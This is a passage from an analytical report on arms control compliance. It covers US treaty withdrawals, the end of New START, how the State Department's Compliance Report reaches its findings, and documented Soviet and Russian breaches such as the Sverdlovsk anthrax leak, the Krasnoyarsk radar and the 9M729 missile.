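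The working group met again in August 2026. The only working paper submitted by the start of the session came from Iran and was on a different subject, and American delegates raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft text on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Trump's promise of a trusted system had led to a list of possible AI tools, but the United States still appeared reluctant to accept binding verification.

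### The Iran deal and the Arms Trade Treaty

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal, a political commitment rather than a treaty, on May 8, 2018. Iran had agreed in 2015 to limit its enrichment of uranium and accept extensive inspections, and in return the United States and others lifted economic sanctions. Trump objected to the deal's terms, because the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years and the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits.

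The Iran nuclear deal had no withdrawal clause or notice period, so Trump could end American participation by announcing it and restoring sanctions. Critics said he had given up working limits with nothing to replace them. A year later, Iran began to exceed those limits, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

In 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo argued that the United States was still a participant in the Iran nuclear deal and could therefore demand the return of UN sanctions on Iran. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, a critique by the Federation of American Scientists, notes that a senior State Department official had already told the Senate that the withdrawal was complete. Most members of the UN Security Council rejected Pompeo's argument. Claiming the deal's benefits two years after leaving it is harder to defend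 than the withdrawal itself, which was at least done openly.

The Arms Trade Treaty mattered less to American policy, since American law already imposed much of what the treaty requires of exporters. Trump announced at a National Rifle Association meeting in April 2019 that he would revoke the American signature, and his administration notified the United Nations that July. He said he was protecting Americans' constitutional right to own guns. Supporters of the treaty replied that it regulates trade between countries, not domestic ownership.

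The administration also complained that Russia and China, two of the largest competing arms exporters, had not joined. This objection was more relevant, but the United States did not reconsider after China joined the following year.

### The INF Treaty and its two reasons

The INF Treaty banned medium-range ground-launched missiles, both conventional and nuclear. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed about 2,600 missiles and launchers, according to *The INF Treaty* (Brookes 2019), a speech by a Heritage Foundation analyst who favored leaving the treaty. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal and suspended its obligations. Russia also suspended the treaty, which ended that August.

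Officials and supporters gave two separate reasons for the withdrawal. The first was a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, which Washington had said since 2014 broke the treaty. The second was that China had never joined, so it was free to build missiles that the treaty prohibited the United States from building. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, then the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles and that about 95 percent of them would violate the treaty if China were a party.

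Only the first reason, Russia's violation, is a response to a breach. China's missiles violated nothing, and they would have remained a problem even if Russia had destroyed every 9M729 it had. Trump combined the two reasons when he said it was unacceptable for the United States to observe the treaty if both Russia and China were building such weapons. When DiNanno later explained the withdrawal in a sentence, he mentioned only Russian violations. That justification is more convenient, but it leaves out China, which was half of the argument made at the time.

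The weight of each reason is difficult to measure. Zhao (2018), in *Why China Is Worried About the End of the INF Treaty*, thought the decision to leave reflected a widespread and long-standing concern in Washington about Chinese missiles. But the Obama administration had stayed in the treaty despite that concern, and American diplomats had pressed Russia about its missile for more than five years. The Russian violation gave Washington a legal and political case for leaving, and China's missiles made a return to the treaty unattractive even if Russia complied.

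FAS agreed that Russia was probably cheating but considered the withdrawal a mistake. The State Department called the withdrawal a remedy for Russia's breach, but it freed Russia to deploy the prohibited missiles openly and made the two governments look equally responsible, although the United States had probably complied with the treaty. The United States had previously stayed in the treaty and put pressure on Moscow, and NATO preferred that policy until Washington changed its position. Brookes countered that ignoring the violation would encourage more. That is a fair argument against doing nothing, but the United States could have responded without leaving.

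Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States launched a missile that the treaty would have prohibited. In February 2026, DiNanno said that new American missiles in this class were close to deployment. Russia had said for a time that it would not deploy such missiles first, but Putin ended that moratorium, citing the arrival of American and other Western missiles in Europe and Asia, according to the Kremlin's *Meeting with permanent members of the Security Council* (2025). Zhao had warned that China would also react, because its strategists feared that nearby missiles could threaten its small nuclear force.

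### The Open Skies Treaty

In May 2020 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members photograph one another's territory from the air, and it left that November. It accused Russia of restricting flights near Georgia's breakaway regions and over Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. It also accused Russia of refusing a flight over a military exercise in 2019.

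The withdrawal followed the treaty's own procedure, but its legality under American law was less clear. A law required the administration to notify Congress 120 days before notifying the other members, and the administration did not wait. Its lawyers said that the requirement unconstitutionally limited the president's power over treaties.

European governments shared some of the American complaints but wanted the treaty to continue, partly because few of them have satellites comparable to American ones. Russia demanded assurances that the remaining members would not pass photographs to the United States, did not get them, and withdrew in 2021, so European governments could no longer use the treaty to monitor Russia.

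DiNanno has said that Russian violations of the Open Skies Treaty and the INF Treaty created "an intolerable disadvantage" for the United States. That is strong language for the Open Skies dispute. Russia was limiting some flights, but American aircraft could still photograph most of the country, and American satellites could photograph the rest.

### The end of New START

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and a total of 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The limit of 800 did not apply to warheads, and one missile can carry several. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts that on-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to stay within the numerical limits.

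New START expired on February 5, 2026. The United States and Russia could not legally extend it again, but they could have kept its limits voluntarily, as Putin proposed on September 22, 2025. He said that Russia would observe them for another year if the United States did the same and avoided steps that upset the nuclear balance. He cited American plans to put missile interceptors in space as one such step. Liang (2025) points out in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* that Putin did not ask for a signed agreement or even an American announcement.

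Trump first called the Russian proposal a good idea, but the day before New START expired, the Russian foreign ministry said that Washington had still not formally replied (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). On the day the treaty ended, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and proposed a new one. Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed keeping the limits informally for six months. According to the Los Angeles Times, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions but said an informal extension was hard to imagine. Asked by a reporter whether the two sides had agreed to keep to the treaty's terms, the White House press secretary answered, "Not to my knowledge" (Tandon, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, 2026).

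The United States never sent Putin a formal refusal, but DiNanno's speech in Geneva the next day amounted to one. He said extending limits with Russia alone would be "irresponsible and short-sighted".

DiNanno and Secretary of State Marco Rubio put China first among their reasons. Rubio wrote in *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control* that China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and could pass 1,000 by 2030. DiNanno argued that limits designed in 2010 for two large arsenals could not deter a third. Trump had been less categorical a month earlier, when he told the New York Times that he would make a deal with Russia without China.

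DiNanno also complained that the treaty did not limit Russia's new cruise missile and torpedo or its shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which he said Russia has thousands. American and Russian leaders had made matching promises in 1991 and 1992 to reduce their shorter-range weapons. DiNanno said the United States kept its promises while Russia modernized and expanded its forces, but according to FAS, Russia carried out most of the reductions and failed only to eliminate all the warheads of its ground forces. These promises were not part of New START, and the United States knew when it signed the treaty that it did not cover shorter-range weapons.

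Rubio's third argument was that Russia had stopped implementing New START in 2023 after "flouting its terms for years", so only the United States would have been bound. Russia's suspension of the treaty supports his argument on inspections and data exchanges. His claim that Russia had violated the treaty for years is hard to reconcile with the State Department's own 2020 Compliance Report, which found Russia in compliance. Putin was also offering limits on both countries.

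The stronger argument against the offer was that nobody could have verified compliance. In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein 2026), Jeffrey Lewis observes that keeping only the treaty's numerical limits would have meant giving up its definitions as well as its inspections. Each government could then have decided for itself which weapons counted. Satellites would still have shown some of what Russia was doing, but they cannot easily count the warheads inside a missile.

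Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told a Senate committee that if the limits disappeared, Russia could add warheads to its existing missiles faster than the United States could. DiNanno, by contrast, saw the end of the limits as an opportunity, because the United States also has warheads in reserve and could now deploy more of them. On February 11, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

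The broader agreement meant to replace New START has not been reached. China's ambassador for disarmament replied to DiNanno that Beijing would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage". By December 2026 the United States was not negotiating limits with China or Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The Arms Control Association also reports that Trump said in November that China had offered to stop its buildup if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, a cut he described as hard to make. Beijing has not published such an offer.

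### Notice, reasons and cost

The American government announced each of these decisions and explained it. Where a treaty required notice, the United States gave it and waited.

The explanations also show how far the United States will tolerate a limit that has become burdensome. Russia's conduct accounts for the Open Skies withdrawal and part of the INF withdrawal. In the ABM case, and in the part of the INF case that concerned China, the United States wanted weapons that it had promised not to build. With Iran it wanted to use sanctions that it had promised to lift, and after New START it wanted the freedom to deploy more warheads. The Arms Trade Treaty fits this pattern least, because it would have burdened the United States very little.

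The administrations of George W. Bush and Donald Trump made all of these decisions. Democratic presidents have been more willing to keep limits, and Biden extended New START within weeks of taking office. But he did not return to the Open Skies Treaty, and he failed to revive the Iran deal. Other governments therefore have to consider who might be president next and whether a later president could repair an agreement after the United States left it.

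## Who issues verdicts on compliance

Treaty withdrawals are public record, but no court or agency has general authority to rule on alleged breaches of arms control agreements. Many of the accusations against China and Russia come from the U.S. State Department's Compliance Report.

### How the State Department reaches its findings

The president must send the report to six committees of Congress by April 15 each year. Under the statute, which PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress* reproduces, the secretary of state prepares it after consulting the defense and energy secretaries and the country's most senior military officer, but the report needs the agreement of the director of national intelligence. If the State Department raises a significant question about another country's compliance, it must discuss that question in every later edition until the matter is closed.

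U.S. officials compare the exact wording of an obligation with what they know about a country's conduct, according to the State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). The intelligence agencies supply the underlying facts, and officials also draw on inspections, data exchanges, public sources, diplomatic contacts and any explanation the country has offered. Secret and top-secret annexes contain further evidence, and some findings may appear only there.

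In the report, a "violation" means the United States has determined that a country acted contrary to a legally binding obligation. A "concern" means officials have reason to suspect this, but the facts or the law are too uncertain for a determination. For political commitments, officials use "adherence" instead of "compliance". Over the years they have also used "probably" and "likely", which the introduction does not define.

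The 2025 edition, which covers conduct in 2024, has examples of each grade. Russia and North Korea are "in violation" of the Biological Weapons Convention, while China's and Iran's activities raise "concerns". The evidence does not support a conclusion that Burma violated the NPT, but the United States remains concerned about its past nuclear work. On nuclear testing, the department identified no new issues in the public text but remained concerned about Russia and China, citing their lack of transparency and issues it had raised before.

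In February 2026 DiNanno went further and accused China of a specific nuclear test in 2020. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026) points out that neither the 2025 edition nor the Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military mentions such a test. The evidence may have been in a classified annex, or analysts may have reached their conclusion later. Either way, the accusation became public in a speech, which does not have to meet the statute's requirements for the report.

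The April 2025 edition was still the most recent when DiNanno spoke. The next was due on April 15, 2026, and it is unclear whether the State Department has published it. If the president misses the deadline, the director of national intelligence must send Congress a separate assessment by June 15.

### The American verdict on the United States

The State Department declared that the United States complied with all its arms control obligations in 2024. The law also calls for a list of any substantive questions raised about American conduct in the preceding year, along with any corrective action. The public text of the 2025 edition lists no such questions. It says that when other countries have formally raised a "legitimate" concern, the United States has reviewed its actions "to confirm" that they complied. The verdict may well be right, but a review described in those terms is weak evidence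 for it.

New START shows how hard it is for a government to judge its own conduct. After Russia suspended its participation, the United States also withheld data and notifications and stopped facilitating inspections. The State Department called Russia's conduct a violation but described the US measures as lawful countermeasures because they responded to a breach, came with notice, and were proportionate and reversible. That legal argument is respectable, and the United States kept to the treaty's numerical limits, but the same government chose the countermeasures and judged them lawful.

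A similar question arises over the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. When Russia suspended the treaty in 2007, the United States said it had no legal right to do so. In December 2023 the United States suspended its own obligations, citing a fundamental change of circumstances. Its case was stronger than Russia's had been, because Russia had by then left the treaty and invaded another member, but again no outside body examined it.

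The report also covers only agreements in which the United States takes part. It therefore gives no verdict on the Arms Trade Treaty or the test ban treaty, and a government that left every agreement would have no violations to report. In 2020, FAS noted that the State Department had devoted three and a half pages to whether Russia had kept its 1991 and 1992 promises on shorter-range nuclear weapons, but had not mentioned a planned American sea-launched nuclear missile that FAS believed would break the matching American promise.

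### From the Soviet reports to the disputed editions

The series began in 1984 with a report on Soviet violations alone. By 1985 the United States claimed to have found nine. These early reports used "violation" for breaches of political commitments as well as treaties. Ford (2020) recounts this history in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, written while he was the State Department official responsible for arms control. After the Cold War, the reports expanded to cover many more countries and agreements. A separate arms control agency prepared them until the State Department absorbed it in 1999.

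Ford argues that Moscow cheats more when its relations with Washington are tense. The reports fit that argument, but they would look much the same if American officials simply judged Russia more harshly in bad times. The findings on biological weapons show how hard it is to separate the two explanations:

- In 2005 the State Department said that Russia still had an offensive program, in violation of the convention.
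- In 2010 it saw "no indications" that Russian research had a forbidden purpose, though it remained unclear whether Russia had disposed of what it inherited from the Soviet program.
- In 2020 it said only that it could not conclude that Russia had disposed of that program.
- In 2021 it again found a violation, in a passage quoted in a Senate bill in the U.S. Congress.

By 2025 the department was saying that Russia had absorbed the Soviet program and never dismantled it. If so, the 2010 edition was too generous. Party politics doesn't explain the changes well, because the cautious 2020 wording came from the Trump administration and the firmer 2021 wording appeared under Biden. New intelligence might explain them, but outsiders cannot tell.

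The 2019 edition contained much more than its predecessor. It added profiles of countries other than Russia to the chapter on biological weapons, according to a comparison by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It also included the charge that Russia had conducted nuclear tests with an explosive yield, which the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had already made in public. The department released a summary of the 2020 edition the following April and the full text in June. *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report* (Loftis, 2020) describes charges in the summary that were not in the 2019 edition.

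FAS objected mainly that readers could not check the charges. The State Department said that Russia had conducted experiments with a nuclear yield, but that it did not know how many, "if any", had taken place in 2019. These statements are compatible, since the first also covered earlier years, but the public text contained no evidence for either. The department said of China only that it could not rule out activities inconsistent with the country's moratorium. The details in both cases were in a classified annex.

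The charges also depend on how one interprets the testing moratoria that Russia and China declared for themselves. American officials judged them by the zero-yield standard, which forbids any self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

FAS also thought the administration was using the report to justify leaving treaties. Officials cited Russian cheating on other agreements as a reason to doubt New START, although the same edition found Russia in compliance with that treaty. This criticism concerns how officials used the findings, so it could be correct even if every finding was accurate.

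The argument for secrecy is that evidence can reveal how the United States obtained it. A government that learns which source or sensor exposed its violation can hide the next one better. The statute therefore allows classified annexes, which go to the congressional committees, so the evidence gets some scrutiny outside the executive branch. Ford notes that officials told readers as early as 1985 that they had left some issues out of the public report. Secrecy may be necessary, but it means that foreign governments and the public have to take the charge on trust.

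### What other assessors can see

International inspectors have access that private analysts lack, but only within the limits of their treaties. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention rely first on members' own declarations. Every member must report relevant chemicals and facilities each year, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Inspectors can then check the declared sites, and in 2023 they verified that the United States had destroyed its stockpile. Undeclared plants are much harder for them to find.

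The International Atomic Energy Agency can say little about the three countries. The NPT requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards, so the agency can investigate Syria or Iran, but it does not inspect the arsenals of the recognized nuclear powers. The test ban organization can monitor all three, and its head said that its sensors had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the day DiNanno named. This does not exclude an explosion too small for the network to detect.

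Biological weapons still have no inspectorate. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) proposes a body that would assess compliance and let countries appeal against its verdicts. A country that objects to the American Compliance Report cannot appeal. Under an AI agreement without its own inspectors, each party would likewise rely on its own intelligence and dispute the other's.

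International agencies also depend on governments for money. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) reports that the United States is restricting funds for two leading agencies, even though the State Department says they directly advance American security. The United States has also halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026). If the cuts weaken these programs, other countries will have fewer alternatives to American findings.

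Russia and China mostly answer those findings with denials. In 2020 a Russian deputy foreign minister urged Washington to stop "misinforming the global community", and a Chinese spokesperson declined to "dignify" the testing charge with a refutation. China's ambassador replied to DiNanno in 2026 that Beijing had "always adhered" to the suspension of nuclear tests, according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). A government would say this whether or not it was guilty, so such statements barely help to settle the question, and an invitation to inspect the test site would help more.

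Moscow, in turn, maintains that the United States was the one violating New START, Kommersant reported in August 2026. Since 2022 it has accused Washington of funding laboratories in Ukraine that developed components of biological weapons, which Ukraine denies. The United Nations said in March 2022 that it had no information about a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. In November 2022 the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an investigation.

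In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the departing US director of national intelligence, released material about the laboratories. According to Kommersant, it shows that about 40 American biological laboratories in Ukraine studied pathogens. The convention permits such research for peaceful or protective purposes, so that description alone does not establish a breach.

Independent analysts work mainly from satellite images, seismic records and official documents. They can spot new construction at a test site but usually cannot tell what happened inside a tunnel. Their judgment is most persuasive when it goes against their own policy preferences, as FAS's did on Russia and the INF Treaty.

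### Fu Cong's list and Voice of America's check

The table lists the omissions from the Compliance Report that Fu alleged in 2020, each with Voice of America's verdict and a comparison with the evidence.

| Fu's charge against the United States | VOA's verdict | How the charge holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew from the ABM Treaty, Iran deal, INF Treaty and Open Skies Treaty | Misleading | Washington did announce all four exits; Fu left out its reasons |
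| Renounced its signature of the Arms Trade Treaty | True | Correct |
| Blocked negotiation of a biological weapons protocol | Misleading | Largely correct |
| Was the only possessor of chemical weapons that had not finished destroying them | False | Correct only for countries with declared stockpiles under the convention |
| Was considering new nuclear tests | Reportedly true | Rested on a Washington Post report citing anonymous officials |
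| Delayed the extension of New START | None | FAS made the same complaint; the extension came in 2021 |

VOA called the first charge misleading because it oversimplified the withdrawals. Russia's restrictions on Open Skies flights are relevant context, but even if they justified leaving that treaty, the withdrawal still happened. VOA had a stronger point about the INF Treaty, because the Compliance Report did discuss that withdrawal and so had not omitted it.

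Mahley rejected the biological weapons protocol outright for the United States on July 25, 2001. VOA wrongly wrote that the United States threatened to block the text after the attacks of September 11. This error makes the American refusal look weaker than it was and suggests that it was a reaction to terrorism.

The chemical weapons charge depends on the meaning of "possessor". VOA cited suspected stocks in North Korea and Egypt, Syria's use of chemical weapons, and old Japanese munitions in China. But North Korea and Egypt have never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the convention has separate rules for weapons abandoned in another country, such as the Japanese munitions. In 2020, the United States was the only country still destroying a declared stockpile of its own.

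This was the most serious item on Fu's list, because the convention's final deadline for destruction had passed in 2012. The other members had agreed to let the work continue, and Russia, which missed the same deadline, finished in 2017. The delay still makes the State Department's 2020 claim of full American compliance look too simple.

VOA's two weakest judgments both favored the U.S. government, which funds it. But VOA also accepted two of Fu's charges, noting that one rested on press reports, so its funding did not dictate the result. Fu did not answer any of the American charges against China. His list is useful evidence about American conduct, but it does not show that China has kept its promises.

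### Verdicts that later evidence settled

Some American accusations have proved correct. In 1984 the United States said that the Soviet Union had an offensive biological weapons program, and in April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin confirmed that one had existed. Independent scientists have disputed the accompanying charge that the Soviets had been involved in using toxin weapons, and Yeltsin's admission did not confirm it. The United States was also right that a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, broke the ABM Treaty. Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze conceded "a clear violation", and by 1991 the Soviets had begun to dismantle the radar.

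Other suspicions were wrong. In several reports in the 1980s, American officials said Soviet underground tests might be breaking the 150-kiloton limit. Joint verification experiments by the two governments later showed that the Soviets had not been cheating, according to Ford, who is otherwise harshly critical of Moscow's record.

The worst failure was the 2002 judgment by American intelligence agencies that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. UN inspectors found neither weapons stockpiles nor a revived nuclear program before the 2003 invasion, and an American-led search found neither afterward. The judgment appeared in an intelligence estimate, not in the Compliance Report, but the same agencies supply facts for that report. Iraq had hidden weapons programs before 1991, and this record misled analysts into taking its later evasiveness as a sign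 that it was doing so again.

American officials have also been too cautious. The 1993 report mentioned claims that Russia had developed a new nerve agent but said the United States lacked the information to judge them. Russia used an agent of this type, novichok, in Britain in 2018. From 2010 to 2013 the public reports said no issues had arisen under the INF Treaty, although Washington later concluded that Russia had begun flight tests of a prohibited missile in 2008. Officials may have known more than they published, since they raised the missile with Moscow in May 2013, more than a year before the 2014 edition made the charge public.

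These cases are too few and too unusual to give an accuracy rate. Most were settled because a government confessed, permitted measurements or lost a war, and many other accusations remain open. Still, these cases suggest that an American finding of "violation" should be taken seriously, especially when it concerns something outsiders can observe, such as a radar. A "concern" is a reason to investigate, not a proven breach. The absence of a public finding does not show that a country complied. None of these cases involved China, so they are weak evidence of how accurate American judgments of China are.

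## Soviet and Russian breaches

Moscow has admitted two serious breaches of arms control treaties, the Soviet germ weapons program and the Krasnoyarsk radar. It still denies two others, a banned cruise missile and an undeclared nerve agent program. The evidence for these two is strong but comes mostly from Western governments. In other cases, above all New START, Russia openly stopped carrying out a treaty, and the only dispute is whether it had the right to.

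### The germ weapons program

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of its three official custodians. After the convention took effect in 1975, the Soviet government continued to develop and produce biological weapons, largely through Biopreparat, an organization that was presented as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The convention had no inspectors, but an accident and a defection helped expose the program.

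In April and May 1979, anthrax killed scores of people in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals. Soviet officials said that cattle had caught the disease from contaminated bone meal and that people had eaten meat sold illegally from private farms. This was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region's soil. When the Carter administration blamed a "lethal biological agent" in early 1980, some allies and independent experts thought its evidence was thin, according to *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in '79* (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

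Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time. In a newspaper interview in May 1992, as president of Russia, he said the KGB had privately admitted that military work caused the outbreak. He had complained to the head of the KGB, who told the defense minister to close the laboratories, but Yeltsin later learned that the military had moved them to another region. He said he had kept silent for so long because nobody had asked him.

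Scientists then confirmed the cause independently. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Matthew Meselson and colleagues, mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow zone running south from a military laboratory to the city limit, and livestock had died farther along the same line. The wind had blown from the north shortly before the outbreak, so the pattern fit an airborne release from the laboratory rather than contaminated meat. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. He thought hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown toward the city.

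The leak exposed one laboratory, and Western governments learned much more about the wider program in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. In April 1992 Yeltsin banned the work by decree, and that September Russian officials confirmed to American and British diplomats that the program had existed, according to a State Department briefing that FAS has posted.

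In the three governments' joint statement, also posted by FAS, Russia said it had ended offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines and halved the staff of its military biological programs. The governments also agreed to work on arrangements for visiting one another's military biological sites, with sampling and interviews. But Russia had still not let Western inspectors into the Sverdlovsk laboratory when PBS Frontline reported on it several years later. Two senior Russian officials, one of them the head of Yeltsin's own committee on the chemical and biological weapons treaties, still publicly doubted that the laboratory had caused the outbreak. Yeltsin's admission therefore establishes the Soviet breach but does not show whether Russia ended the offensive work.

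### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A large radar deep inside the country could also help guide interceptors. Because such radars take years to build, the rule gave each side early notice if the other was preparing a nationwide missile defense. The Soviet Union built such a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 750 kilometers from the nearest border, facing northeast across its own territory.

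An American satellite found the radar in July 1983. Cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed its discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) compared it with similar radars and estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years earlier. A later newspaper account put the start around 1979. The Soviets could hardly have expected to hide the radar forever, since one of its buildings was to be 86 meters high. They lied about its purpose instead, saying it would track satellites, which the treaty allowed.

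American officials publicly described the radar as a future "battle manager" for missile defenses, but their own photo analysts judged in a then-secret report that it was for early warning. Its antennas tilted at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars, whereas the battle-management radars near Moscow tilted at 25. This made the radar less alarming, but it was still illegal because the treaty also banned early-warning radars at that location. One American specialist observed that the Soviets could have complied by building on the periphery at somewhat higher cost. Kenneth Adelman, who headed the US arms control agency, said that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security.

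By late 1987 the Soviet leadership was seeking a deal over its Siberian radar. In *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (1987), Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and five other senior officials proposed freezing work on the radar if the United States did the same with its new radars in Greenland and England. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. They argued that the American radars were illegal because they stood outside American territory. The United States replied that it was modernizing existing radars. The Soviet complaint had some merit because the new radars were more capable than the old ones, but it did not make the Siberian radar legal.

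The United States refused to trade and said it would conclude no new strategic arms treaty until the Soviets corrected the violation. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev dropped his conditions in September 1989. A month later, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders about it. It may have done so in the early years, but Shevardnadze had signed a detailed memorandum on the dispute two years before his speech. Dismantling began in the spring of 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

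### The 9M729 cruise missile

Russia has never admitted violating the INF Treaty, and the evidence that it did remains largely secret. The fullest official account is by Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, he explained how Russia disguised its tests of the 9M729, the missile at issue.

The treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles began at a range of 500 kilometers, but it allowed countries to test missiles intended for ships or aircraft from fixed launchers on land. According to Coats, Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometers, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometers. Either test could pass as legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile, ground-launched missile of prohibited range.

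Russia probably began developing the missile secretly by the mid-2000s. According to Ford, it was openly seeking to end or change the treaty by 2004. It started flight tests in 2008, which no inspectors observed because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as Brookes notes. The United States complained privately in 2013 and publicly from 2014, without success. The treaty's commission for resolving disputes met in November 2016 and December 2017 but did not settle the matter.

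Russia denied wrongdoing and asked for more information, which Coats took as an attempt to find out how the United States had detected the tests. Russia acknowledged the missile only after Washington published its designation in late 2017. It then said the missile could not fly far enough to break the treaty, and in January 2019 it put a launcher on display and gave the range as 480 kilometers. The missile's range could not be verified from a static display, and Russia still refused to answer questions about the tests from the fixed launcher.

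Outsiders have not seen the American flight data, but the Dutch government said its own intelligence confirmed the violation, and NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the charge in December 2018. By then Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile. Russia very likely broke the treaty, although this is less certain than the Krasnoyarsk violation. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

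### The Aegis Ashore countercharge

According to The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018), Russia accused the United States of breaking the INF Treaty with its armed drones, the target missiles in its missile defense tests, and its land-based launchers in Europe. Washington answered that drones return to base and are not missiles, and that the treaty permitted the boosters in its target missiles.

Russia's most serious charge was about launchers. American warships use the Mk 41 launcher to fire both defensive interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can fly much farther than 500 kilometers. The United States installed a land-based version in Romania, and later in Poland, as part of the Aegis Ashore missile defense system. Russia argued that any land-based launcher that could hold Tomahawks was banned, even if it held only interceptors.

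The United States answered that the land-based system lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment needed to launch a Tomahawk. Brookes called the Russian charge hypothetical and probably a distraction. It was hypothetical in that nobody had shown there were Tomahawks at either site, but the treaty covered launchers as well as missiles, so Russia had a reason to ask what these launchers could do.

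That question looked more reasonable after the United States left the treaty, because the first missile it then tested was a Tomahawk fired from a Mk 41 launcher on land. The Pentagon said that the system differed from Aegis Ashore. The test showed that the basic launcher could work on land, but not that the United States had broken the treaty while it was in force. In early 2022 Washington offered to discuss letting Russia confirm that the two Aegis Ashore sites held no Tomahawks, in return for similar access to two Russian missile bases. Russia invaded Ukraine weeks later, and nothing came of the offer.

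### Nerve agents and the war in Ukraine

In 2017 Russia finished destroying the stockpile it had declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But it never declared a family of nerve agents known as novichok, which the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov had revealed in the early 1990s. In 2003 and 2005 the State Department found that Russia had violated the convention by making incomplete declarations. By 2010 it said only that it could not tell whether the declarations were complete.

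Britain says that in March 2018 two Russian military intelligence officers put the nerve agent novichok on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. He and his daughter survived, but Dawn Sturgess, another British resident, later died after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. A German military laboratory identified a nerve agent of the same family, and laboratories in France and Sweden agreed.

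The OPCW, which oversees the convention, took its own samples in both cases. It confirmed Britain's identification of the substance in the Skripal case and found a novichok-type agent in Navalny's blood and urine. It did not say who had made or used the poison in either case. Britain used police and intelligence evidence to attribute the Skripal attack to Russia, and a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Putin must have authorized it. Russia denies responsibility for both poisonings and never opened a criminal case over Navalny's, which happened on Russian territory.

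These attacks strongly suggest that Russia kept an undeclared nerve agent capability after joining the convention, as the State Department concluded in 2020. Assassination requires very little poison, so the attacks do not show how large that capability was or establish that Russia hid a stockpile for use in war.

Western governments also accuse Russia of using chemicals against Ukrainian troops. The convention allows police to use riot control agents such as tear gas but forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare. A 2025 statement by the United States cites three OPCW reports that found such agents in munitions Ukrainian forces recovered at the front, though the OPCW did not assign blame. The United States also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Its evidence included a laboratory analysis of a Ukrainian gas mask filter, according to FDD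 (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank.

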